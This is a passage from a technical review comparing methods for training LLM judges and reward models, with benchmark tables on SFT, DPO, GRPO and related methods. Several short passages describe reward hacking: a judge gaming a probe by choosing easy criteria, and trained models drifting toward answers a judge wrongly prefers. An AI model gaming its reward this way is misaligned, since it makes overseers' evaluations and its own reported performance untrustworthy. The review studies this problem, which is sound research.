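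Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with three more familiar kinds of training. The SFT judge imitated human critiques, the DPO judge learnt from pairs of its own right and wrong judgements, and the GRPO judge learnt by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts in the right format. These are the average accuracies on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
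| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| DPO | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH's critiques also matched human critiques more closely than the SFT, DPO and GRPO judges' critiques did, at similar length, even though the SFT judge had trained directly on human critiques.

Training without the key-point reward raised the share of correct verdicts that had unreliable critiques from 28.1% to 34.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.1% to 25.8% for Gemma. Even with the reward, agreement with human critiques was low. On pairs that all the compared judges got right, the F1 score was 18.2 out of 100 for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma.

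The formula counts only the listed key points, so a judge isn't penalised for a false claim about something else. The list may also be wrong. For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the model that writes the key points is trained only on whether its points favour critiques with correct verdicts over those with wrong ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

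### Checking one criterion at a time

A judge can go through a list of criteria but decide each one to fit a verdict it has already chosen, for instance by declaring answer A the winner on every one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, try to prevent this by having a separate model, called a probe, check each decision. The probe receives the question, both answers and one criterion, and chooses A, B or a tie. It doesn't receive the judge's final verdict or decisions on other criteria, so it can't follow them.

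The judge earns up to 1 point for a correct final verdict, up to 1 for the share of its criterion decisions that agree with the probe, and a small amount for correct formatting. Because the judge writes its own criteria, it must also learn which ones matter. During training, the same model rereads each judgement with a good list of criteria in its prompt, and training mainly reinforces the words that the list makes more likely. The finished judge works without the list or the probe.

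This method needs a strong teacher model but no human critiques. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote criteria, decisions and verdicts for the preference data, and Chen and colleagues kept the evaluations with correct final verdicts. They used 20,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 to train the probe. The filter doesn't check the individual decisions, so the probe may learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

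They compared the results with human feedback from HelpSteer3:

| Training | Correct verdicts | Criteria match human ones | Correct decisions on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| SFT, then verdict reward only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method without the list | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| Full method without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

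Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's final verdicts more accurate but its individual decisions less accurate. This would be expected if the judge was learning to justify a choice it had already made. The probe reversed the decline in the individual decisions, and the list improved the choice of criteria.

The row without the list also shows how a judge might game the probe. That judge's decisions became more accurate, but its criteria matched the human ones less well than after supervised fine-tuning. The reward averages over criteria the judge chooses, so the judge can score well by picking easy criteria and avoiding the one that matters.

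Unlike R-Align, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, this method rewards sound decisions on individual criteria even when the final verdict is wrong. A judgement that agrees with the probe on every criterion but reaches the wrong verdict receives the same reward as one that reaches the right verdict but agrees on none. In RM-NLHF, giving the critique bonus to judgements with wrong verdicts lowered average accuracy from 63.4% to 62.8%. Chen and colleagues did not test a version that withholds the criterion reward when the verdict is wrong.

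The gain in accuracy on standard tests was small. The 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3% when the reward depended only on the verdict and format. Training the probe mattered more than its size. The judge scored 79.7% with a trained 4-billion-parameter probe, but 78.9% with a 32-billion-parameter model that had no special training as a probe.

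## Do the gains hold on harder tests and in use?

Yu and colleagues report RISE-Judge's judging accuracy only on RewardBench, a test that is now easy for good models. Other researchers have tested Con-J-7B more widely, and its results suggest how misleading a strong RewardBench score can be.

### One judge on four tests

Con-J-7B's RewardBench score comes from the test's public leaderboard. Sun and colleagues measured the others for their October 2026 paper.

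| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Position-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.1 | – |
| HelpSteer3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| RM-Bench | 65.6 | – |
| JudgeBench | – | 39.1 |

Con-J scored 21 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. Both scores are ordinary accuracy, so judging in both orders does not explain the drop. The drop was small on safety, from 88.2% to 85.1%, but much larger on mathematics and code. Con-J scored 88.1% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, but only 58.2% on mathematics and 51.0% on code in RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. The formatting clue in RewardBench's mathematics pairs may explain part of the drop, since on RM-Bench the judge has to find the error itself.

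On the same HelpSteer3 pairs, Con-J's accuracy is 15 points lower when it must pick the better response in both orders. The version of Sun and colleagues' Llama judge trained on verdicts alone fell by a similar amount on RM-Bench, from an ordinary accuracy of 63.3% to a position-consistent accuracy of 46.7%.

Con-J scores 48 points lower on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the scoring rule is stricter. JudgeBench uses position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge chooses correctly in both orders. A rough calculation can separate the two effects, because average accuracy over the two orders equals position-consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice. For the four small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, that share was 32% to 50%. If Con-J changed its choice as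 often, its average accuracy on JudgeBench would be between 55% and 64%. Harder questions would then account for 23 to 32 points of the gap and the stricter rule for 16 to 25.

The ranking of judges also changes on the harder tests. Judge training brought Con-J, a small model, level with GPT-4o only on the easy test, RewardBench, where it scored slightly above GPT-4o's 86.7%. On RM-Bench, GPT-4o leads by 72.5% to 65.6%. GPT-4o is also far ahead on JudgeBench, with about 57% when every pair counts equally, as in Con-J's score. Its published score of 59.8% is the plain average of four subject scores.

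SFR-Judge's lead over GPT-4o is broader. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 4.1 points higher across the seven sets of comparisons that Wang and colleagues used, although it scored 68.9% to GPT-4o's 76.5% on LFQA, a set of long answers to questions. But most of these scores come from the better of two answer orders, so they don't show how the judge would do under the stricter rule.

### Where the best judges stand

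*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, and models scored about 20 points lower on the new test on average. Most of its questions have four answers, one of which is best, so guessing yields 25% on those. In June 2026, the top scores in Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a list of results compiled from papers, were 92.1% on RewardBench 2 and 93.3% on JudgeBench. Stronger general models have appeared since, so the best scores at the end of 2026 may well be higher.

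Those figures are much higher than those from 2025. That year, the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reported that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 80.9% on the JudgeBench leaderboard. The post's own evaluation measured 82% for Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model that produces its score in a single step. The best earlier scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss had reached 74%.

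The JudgeBench score of 93.3% comes from OpenRS, which involves no judge training. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified language model a written guideline for writing its own criteria. The model identifies how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for that pair. It scores each criterion from −2 to 2 according to which answer is better, and a program outside the model computes the weighted average.

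The guideline itself went through a kind of training. A second model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the search kept the versions that best matched the judge's choices to human ones on about 2,000 comparisons, none of them from the test sets. The judge in that search had 235 billion parameters, far more than the judges trained in two stages. OpenRS shows that a large model can reach the top scores with instructions alone, but it doesn't show that training a small judge is pointless.

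The choice of starting model may also matter more than the judge training. Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 60.4% in January 2026 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a newer general model of similar total size, at 83.9%. RISE-Judge beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 5.7 points on RewardBench. The gaps aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but a developer who starts from an old model could lose the benefit of judge training.

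Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the test has the same name. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer question in RewardBench 2 into three pairs. A judge that gets each of the three comparisons right 90% of the time, independently, would pick the best of the four answers only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), so the paired version gives much higher scores. Papers also average scores differently. Chen and colleagues list 129 chat prompts and 529 mathematics prompts in RM-Bench, so an average over subjects gives each chat prompt about four times the weight of a mathematics prompt. Test data can also leak into training sets, and Yu and colleagues left some models out of their RewardBench comparison for that reason.

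Judges still show weaknesses on newer tests of specialised work. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 tasks in which an AI system calls software tools in sequence. Every judge, whatever its size, levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on the hard tasks when it had no reference solution. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), all 26 judges were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordered answers, renamed variables or misleading code comments.

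### Position and length bias

RISE-Judge's filters for answer order and length apply only to its training data. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the finished judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, or how often it picks the longer one, so the effect of the filters is unknown.

Reducing position bias may not require special training data. DPO made Sun and colleagues' judges much more consistent, although no training example appeared in both orders and the loss did not reward consistency. Wang and colleagues tested for a wider range of biases with EvalBiasBench, a set of pairs designed to mislead a judge. The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge scored 85.0%, Con-J 82.5% and GPT-4o 76.3%. Every published score is a multiple of 1.25, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the test has only 80 pairs and that the gap between SFR-Judge and GPT-4o may amount to seven questions.

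In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the DPO stage mainly to make judges more resistant to bias, and added a third stage. They trained judges of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 16,000 examples derived from JudgeLM's records.

Yang and colleagues include explicit criteria in the input for supervised fine-tuning, and in some examples the judge must write the criteria itself. For DPO, they alter features that shouldn't affect the verdict, including the order, length and format of the answers. The chosen judgement follows the criteria despite the change, and the rejected one shows a bias. A stronger teacher writes the chosen judgements, and the current judge or a weaker one writes the rejected ones, so DPO may also teach the judge to imitate the teacher's style. RISE-Judge avoids this problem by sampling both judgements from one model.

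The third stage, reinforcement learning, aims to make the marks a judge gives to separate answers agree with its comparisons of those answers. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave two shortened versions of a sentence 6 and 8 out of 10, then called them a tie. FairJudge earns 2 points for a comparison that fits the reference marks, and up to 2 points for a single mark, minus that mark's distance from the reference. This formula encourages agreement only indirectly, by pulling marks and comparisons towards the same reference, without checking them against each other.

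The 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference verdicts, with each stage left out in turn, was:

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without SFT | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

Every stage helped on every test, which is good evidence for the full sequence. Leaving out the DPO stage hurt performance least on PandaLM and JudgeLM and most on FairJudge-Benchmark-1K. The last comes from the same process as the training data, so a model may score well on it by learning patterns specific to that data. PandaLM has human labels and is the more independent check.

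FairJudge's marks for individual answers agreed with its comparisons between answers 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the starting model. The paper also aims to reduce bias, but its tables don't measure position or length bias separately, so a higher overall score could come from less bias or from better judging in general. On RewardBench, FairJudge scored 84.8%, which is 2.7 points above its starting model but below the 88.2% scored by the 7-billion-parameter RISE-Judge.

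### Labels for training other models

Yu and colleagues also used RISE-Judge to choose training data for one of their company's internal models. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A knockout takes 15 comparisons to find a winner, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 120. The two best and two worst answers supplied the pairs for DPO. Yu and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o as the judge and tested the resulting models on AlignBench, a set of Chinese-language requests:

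| Source of labels | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| RISE-Judge | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

RISE-Judge's labels gave the best result on every measure, but its lead over GPT-4o is uncertain. In each row of the table, the overall score is lower than both the language and reasoning scores, so it can't be their average. RISE-Judge leads by 0.02 on language and 0.11 on reasoning, but by 0.20 overall. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Other researchers can't rerun the experiment because the model is internal.

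Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with public models. They used the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge to score answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1 to 5, then trained Llama with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored answer to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, where a language model decides which of two answers is better, the trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo 42.5% of the time. Llama models trained with labels from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, and PairRM, a small comparison model, won 40.5% and 39.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues took these last two results from an earlier paper, so differences in the training runs could explain part of the 2-point gap between SFR-Judge and ArmoRM.

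A judge that writes critiques can also use them to revise answers, which a scalar model can't do. Wang and colleagues had SFR-Judge rewrite the low-marked answers in line with its critiques, then trained the model to prefer each rewritten answer to the original. This raised the win rate to 44.3%. But SFR-Judge's base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reached 43.6% as the rewriter, so most of the benefit came from rewriting rather than judge training.

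These experiments train a model once on a fixed batch of labels. A judge's task is harder when it keeps choosing between new answers as the model learns, because the model can move towards answers that the judge wrongly prefers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested this in creative writing with judges that either reasoned first or gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but training with the verdict-only judges produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

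With a judge and a writer of 4 billion parameters each, the writer trained by the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961, against 803 for the writer trained by the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated writer wins about 71% of comparisons. The reasoning judge's writer then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with a reasoning judge that had received no judge training. Some partly trained judges also produced better writers than later, more accurate versions of the same judges did.

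The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with those votes on 79% of unseen story pairs. Like the more successful judges, this evaluator was trained by supervised fine-tuning and gives a verdict without reasoning, so it may share some of their preferences. A smaller check with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not have caused the problem. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy on a fixed test is an unreliable way to choose a judge for training other models. This fits RationaleRM's finding that training with judges of similar accuracy can produce models of different quality.

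### What happens to other abilities

To see whether RISE-Judge had kept its other skills, Yu and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat model built on the same base:

| Test | RISE-Judge | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, English) | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, Chinese) | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, Chinese) | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 81.2 | 81.2 |
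| GSM (school mathematics) | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| AlignBench (chat, out of 10) | 7.31 | 7.41 |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 8.89 | 8.82 |
| Average, out of 100 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

The judge's 0.3-point lead depends on CMMLU, and without that test the chat model would be 0.1 points ahead. Yu and colleagues conclude that judge training improves general abilities, because learning to analyse answers closely also helps a model write them. The table can't establish this, since it has no scores for the base model. The model probably had much of its knowledge and mathematical skill before judge training. The chat scores are more surprising, since the base model had no training as an assistant, but about a fifth of the judge's training data was ordinary chat. GPT-4o graded both chat tests, and the MT-Bench score covers only the first turn of each conversation.

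The comparison does support the claim that judge training need not make a model much worse at other tasks. CompassJudger-1-32B, trained on about 900,000 examples, also scored close to the chat model, with an average of 82.7.

### Adapting a judge to specialised work

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RISE-Judge is less reliable on open-ended questions and when it grades a single answer. A developer with a specialised need may therefore have to train a general judge further, as Wang and colleagues did to adapt SFR-Judge-8B to judging answers based on supplied documents.

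The lowest $\beta$ tested, 0.01, produced the best specialist judge, with little loss of general accuracy. This 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% on the 2,000 comparisons in ContextualJudgeBench, roughly matching the 55.3% of OpenAI's o1, a much more expensive model.

The ordinary Llama chat model also did best with $\beta$ at 0.01, so the 10-point advantage of starting from a trained judge doesn't come from using a setting that suited only SFR-Judge. Wang and colleagues tried only one specialism, and there might be a sharper trade-off between new and old skills on a task further from the judge's original training.

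## Is reinforcement learning a better second stage?

With the same data and starting model, reinforcement learning usually produces a slightly more accurate judge than DPO. The lead is mostly under 4 points, although one small model gained much more on hard questions. Reinforcement learning also needs far more computation, and small choices about its data or rewards can ruin a training run.

### Learning from fresh judgements

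RISE-Judge's DPO pairs stay the same while the judge changes, so they may correct mistakes it no longer makes and miss new ones. In online reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgements throughout training. A program rewards those with the right verdict, and training makes them more likely.

Most recent judges of this kind use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge writes a group of judgements for the same question, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the rest of the group. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, give the calculation, which in simplified notation is

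$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_k$ is the reward for judgement $k$, $G$ is the number of judgements in the group and $A_k$ is the judgement's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in a judgement with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

Suppose the judge writes four judgements and only the first has the right verdict. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct judgement gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right, each correct judgement gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the rarer result again has the larger effect.

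If all four verdicts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the question at that step. RISE-Judge's DPO stage can't learn from such a question either, but in online training the question may come up again after the judge has changed. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much one batch can change the judge's output probabilities, and it often adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model.

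With a reward for the verdict alone, GRPO is still outcome-only supervision, so it rewards lucky guesses too.

### Checking solutions step by step

Lucky guesses are less of a problem when the judge must find the first wrong step of a solution than when it compares two answers, where a random guess is right half the time. A six-step solution has seven possible verdicts, including that every step is right, so a correct verdict is better evidence of a sound critique. The judge can also check one step at a time, so that training can use a separate label for each step.

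The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the earliest error. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. The results below are averages over the benchmark's four groups of problems, which range from school exercises to olympiad questions.

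*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two stages as RISE-Judge. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four evaluations of each case from PRM800K, which has human labels for each step. In each evaluation, it reviewed the earlier steps, checked where the current step's data came from, tested the step's consistency and calculations, and ended with yes or no. The evaluations that matched the human label became about 289,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Pairing matching evaluations with non-matching ones then gave about 269,000 DPO pairs. The paper's description suggests that Llama wrote both sides of these pairs, whereas RISE-Judge learns from its own judgements.

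In one test case, the problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime that stops being prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution being judged correctly identifies 19 as prime but doesn't check its reversal, and gives 23 as the answer. Two models that score steps without writing a critique gave the faulty step 0.99 and 0.86 out of 1. R-PRM wrote that the solution had not properly checked the smaller primes, and gave the step 0.05.

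The DPO stage raised R-PRM's ProcessBench score from 65.2 to 70.4, mainly by making the judge stricter. It found the first error in 64.7% of flawed solutions, up from 53.8%, but accepted 77.2% of correct solutions, down from 83.4%. On Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level groups, it rejected more than a third of the correct solutions.

GRPO had a similar effect in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems and critique its own steps. After supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. After GRPO, with a reward for judging the final answer correctly, it accepted 89.8% of its correct answers and rejected 42.6% of its wrong ones.

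DeepCritic, from Yang and colleagues, starts its second stage with a judge fine-tuned on about 4,500 long critiques. GRPO then trains the judge with a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for correctly reporting that there is none, and 0 otherwise. One version trained on 40,700 human-labelled examples, and another on 14,200 automatically labelled ones. To produce the automatic labels, a 7-billion-parameter model tried to finish each solution several times from every step. A step was labelled the first error if every attempt failed from it and from all later steps, while more than half succeeded from each earlier step.

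In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also label steps by attempting to finish the solution, 16 times from each point. Their simplest rule counts a step as good if any attempt succeeds. A second rule compares the success rate before and after the step. If the rate falls from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7 for their larger model, so the step counts as bad even though the solution can still succeed. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. It has no supervised stage on critiques.

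These are the ProcessBench scores of the judges with about 7 billion parameters:

| Judge and training | Labels in the last stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R-PRM, SFT | human | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, SFT and DPO | human | 70.4 |
| DeepCritic, SFT | human | 52.4 |
| DeepCritic, SFT and GRPO | automatic | 61.9 |
| DeepCritic, SFT and GRPO | human | 66.3 |
| StepWiser, GRPO | automatic | 61.9 |

R-PRM, the judge trained with DPO, has the highest score in the table, but that doesn't show that DPO is the better method. R-PRM started from a model specialised in mathematics and trained on far more examples than DeepCritic. It also averages ten evaluations of each step, whereas DeepCritic's scores come from a single judgement of each solution. With only two evaluations per step, R-PRM scored 62.8.

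DeepCritic's critiques also helped correct solutions. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised the solutions that DeepCritic had rejected, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 77% to 82%. With critiques from the model DeepCritic was trained from, accuracy fell slightly, to 76.2%. The gain could come from better explanations or simply from identifying which solutions and steps to revise.

### Fresh samples or better labels?

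Xiong and colleagues compared several versions of their judge with the same step labels, based on the ratio of success rates:

| Version of StepWiser | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, SFT | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Critique and verdict, SFT on filtered samples | 23.1 | – |
| Verdict only, GRPO | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Critique and verdict, GRPO | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Replacing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO added 13.1 points for critique-writing judges at the smaller model size. The fine-tuning loss soon stopped falling. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on fixed samples stagnates and online learning is critical.

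But GRPO differs from training on the fixed samples in two ways. It uses fresh samples, and it also learns from judgements with wrong verdicts, which the fixed samples exclude. Con-J gained almost nothing from imitating its own correct judgements, but improved greatly when DPO added the wrong ones, without any online sampling. StepWiser has no DPO version to separate the two effects, so fresh samples may account for only part of the 13 points.

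The verdict-only judges also improved by 10 to 12 points with GRPO. Part of that gain may come from balancing the data, because Xiong and colleagues gave GRPO equal numbers of good and bad steps but don't describe doing this for the supervised version. When they left balancing out of the full recipe for the 7-billion-parameter judge, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because the judge learnt to approve most steps.

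The labels matter too. With GRPO and critiques unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter StepWiser judge scored 53.8 with the simplest labelling rule and 61.9 with the best one. RL-TANGO, another online judge of similar size, scored 43.9. It checks every step but is rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer. This suggests that step labels help a lot, although RL-TANGO differs from StepWiser in other ways. DeepCritic also scored 4.4 points higher with human labels than with automatic ones, but it had almost three times as many human labels.

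### Comparing whole answers

Two projects, both using pairs of complete answers, come closer to a fair test of DPO against GRPO. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned its judges on 707 carefully chosen examples with critiques by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. It then tried each method as the second stage, using the same preference data.

For DPO, Huang and colleagues built pairs in two ways. One was to sample judgements, much as RISE-Judge does. The other used a separate critic model that writes an argument for a given verdict. When the judge is right, the critic argues for the wrong answer, and this becomes the rejected judgement. When the judge is wrong, the critic supplies the chosen one. The RewardBench scores were:

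| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT on 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on sampled pairs | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs made with the critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

GRPO beat DPO trained on sampled pairs by 2.9 and 3.6 points, but it beat the better DPO version by only 0.9 and 2.0. How the pairs are made therefore matters about as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO. Repeating DPO with new pairs didn't close the gap for Llama, which scored 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2 after one, two and three rounds. EvalPlanner did gain from a second round, but that round also used new questions.

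Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used the same 22,000 synthetic answer pairs as EvalPlanner, so their results compare GRPO with two rounds of DPO. J1 starts from ordinary Llama chat models and has no supervised first stage:

| Test | 8 billion: DPO | 8 billion: GRPO | 70 billion: DPO | 70 billion: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
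| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 53.0 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

PPE is a large collection of comparisons, and FollowBenchEval tests whether answers meet several requirements at once. For the small model, GRPO was better on every test, but the larger judges were close on half of the tests. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are small, so the larger model's leads are only about 12 pairs on JudgeBench and about 8 on FollowBenchEval.

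The small judge's 11.8-point lead on JudgeBench partly reflects more consistent verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. J1 trains on both orders of each pair in the same batch. A version that saw each pair in only one order scored 36.6, still 6 points above EvalPlanner, even though EvalPlanner had sampled judgements in both orders. Plain accuracy, averaged over the two orders, was 50.5% for EvalPlanner, 54.9% for the untrained model and 57.3% for J1. At this size, DPO therefore did not improve the untrained model's performance on JudgeBench.

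GRPO can also reward several judgements together, which is harder to express in a DPO pair. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the small judge only for being right in both answer orders, its JudgeBench score rose from 42.0 to 45.4. They also trained a judge that marks each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better answer gets the higher mark. Answer order can't bias this judge because it sees one answer at a time. It scored 57.7, up from 46.3 for the untrained model used the same way.

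More recent results show a smaller difference. In EnGRICH's 2026 comparison, which used newer starting models than J1, ordinary GRPO led DPO by at most 0.5 points on average.

RISE-Judge has no GRPO version, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a judge of the same size from the same Qwen2.5 family. Their training data also include a filtered part of the Skywork preference collection. RM-R1 was trained first on 8,700 critiques that stronger models wrote after being given the right verdict, and then with GRPO. It scored 91.4 on RewardBench and 73.0 on RMB, another set of preference comparisons, while RISE-Judge scored 92.7 and 73.7. The two judges differ in many ways besides the second stage, but GRPO gave RM-R1 no visible advantage on these tests.

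### A policy-gradient loss on fixed samples

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an idea from reinforcement learning without sampling online. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write several judgements of each pair and kept those with the right verdict, a method called rejection sampling. They then trained their judge on these judgements by supervised fine-tuning, with an extra loss on the token that states the verdict.

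They derive that loss from the policy gradient, which reinforcement learning uses to turn rewards into model updates. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, they drop the terms for every other token. This is sound for tokens after the verdict, but not for the critique, which influences the verdict. The extra loss can therefore teach the judge to state the right verdict after a given critique, but it doesn't train it to write critiques that lead to the right verdict.

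In its basic form, the extra loss simply counts the verdict token twice. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other forms, and the best requires the right verdict to be more probable than the wrong one by a set margin. These are the results for their 7-billion-parameter judge:

| Loss on the verdict | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 60.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 69.9 |
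| DPO-style | 60.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 90.1 | 69.5 |
| Margin | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |

Most of the gain comes from RMB. The DPO-style loss did no better than basic training, but this is weak evidence about DPO on whole judgements. The loss compares only the two possible verdict tokens after a correct critique, which usually already makes the verdict clear.

Zhang and colleagues also tested RISE-Judge more widely than its developers had. The 32-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 7.1 points on RewardBench and 4.0 on JudgeBench, but scored 1.3 points lower on RMB and 6.6 lower on JudgerBenchV2. Zhang and colleagues created JudgerBenchV2, which treats the majority view of three large models as correct. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, RISE-Judge scored 62.9, compared with 79.9 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues had found little loss of general ability,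 but their tests did not include IFEval.

CompassJudger-2 kept nearly all of the chat model's IFEval score, and its RewardBench score of 92.6 roughly matched RISE-Judge's. Its training data cover more kinds of judging and include general instructions, so its loss function may explain little of the difference on IFEval.

### Cost and stability

DPO's main advantage is that the developer generates the judgements only once. RISE-Judge's second stage trains on 20,000 pairs, or 40,000 judgements. StepWiser's runs last 800 steps, each with 1,024 questions and four judgements per question, for a total of about 3.3 million judgements. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took about five days on eight A100 graphics processors, after two weeks of labelling on the same number of processors. GRPO's higher scores therefore come with much more computation, and none of these comparisons gives DPO the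 same amount.

Online training can also stall or collapse. StepWiser's four judgements of each reasoning step soon became so alike that their verdicts were often identical, and progress stopped after about 200 training steps. Xiong and colleagues fixed this by allowing a good token's probability to rise more in one update than a bad token's could fall.

The reward must also be designed carefully. For the 32-billion-parameter Think-J judge, Huang and colleagues combined a reward for a correct verdict with a penalty for bad formatting and a term for how much better one answer was than the other. Removing the formatting penalty lowered the RewardBench score from 90.5 to 79.4, and giving too much weight to the preference-strength term lowered it to 74.8. DPO can also fail, for example by making correct judgements less probable, but it involves fewer of these design choices.

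The extra work of online training grows when the reward depends on the critique. DeCert, which still used DPO in October 2026, checks critiques only once, before training. A judge trained online would need these checks for every new judgement. EnGRICH and the methods that reward decisions on individual criteria require similar extra work, but their rewards can respond as the critiques change.

A developer can also use both methods in turn, as in FairJudge, where DPO and reinforcement learning each added accuracy.

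### Is the supervised stage still needed?

Many judges trained with GRPO keep a supervised first stage, but the benefit varies. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using GRPO with and without this stage, keeping the same detailed prompt. The model scored 91.4 on RewardBench with the supervised stage and 90.8 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The supervised stage may have made training more stable. In Chen and colleagues' runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward rose smoothly when training included the supervised stage, but dropped sharply near the end when that stage was skipped.

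It also changed the judge's criteria in one of the paper's examples, which compares two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms. The judge trained with GRPO alone preferred answer A because it was comprehensive and well organised. The judge trained with both stages gave accuracy the most weight and preferred B, criticising A for listing skin lesions and vision loss. This critique was only partly right, because vision problems are a recognised complication of the disease.

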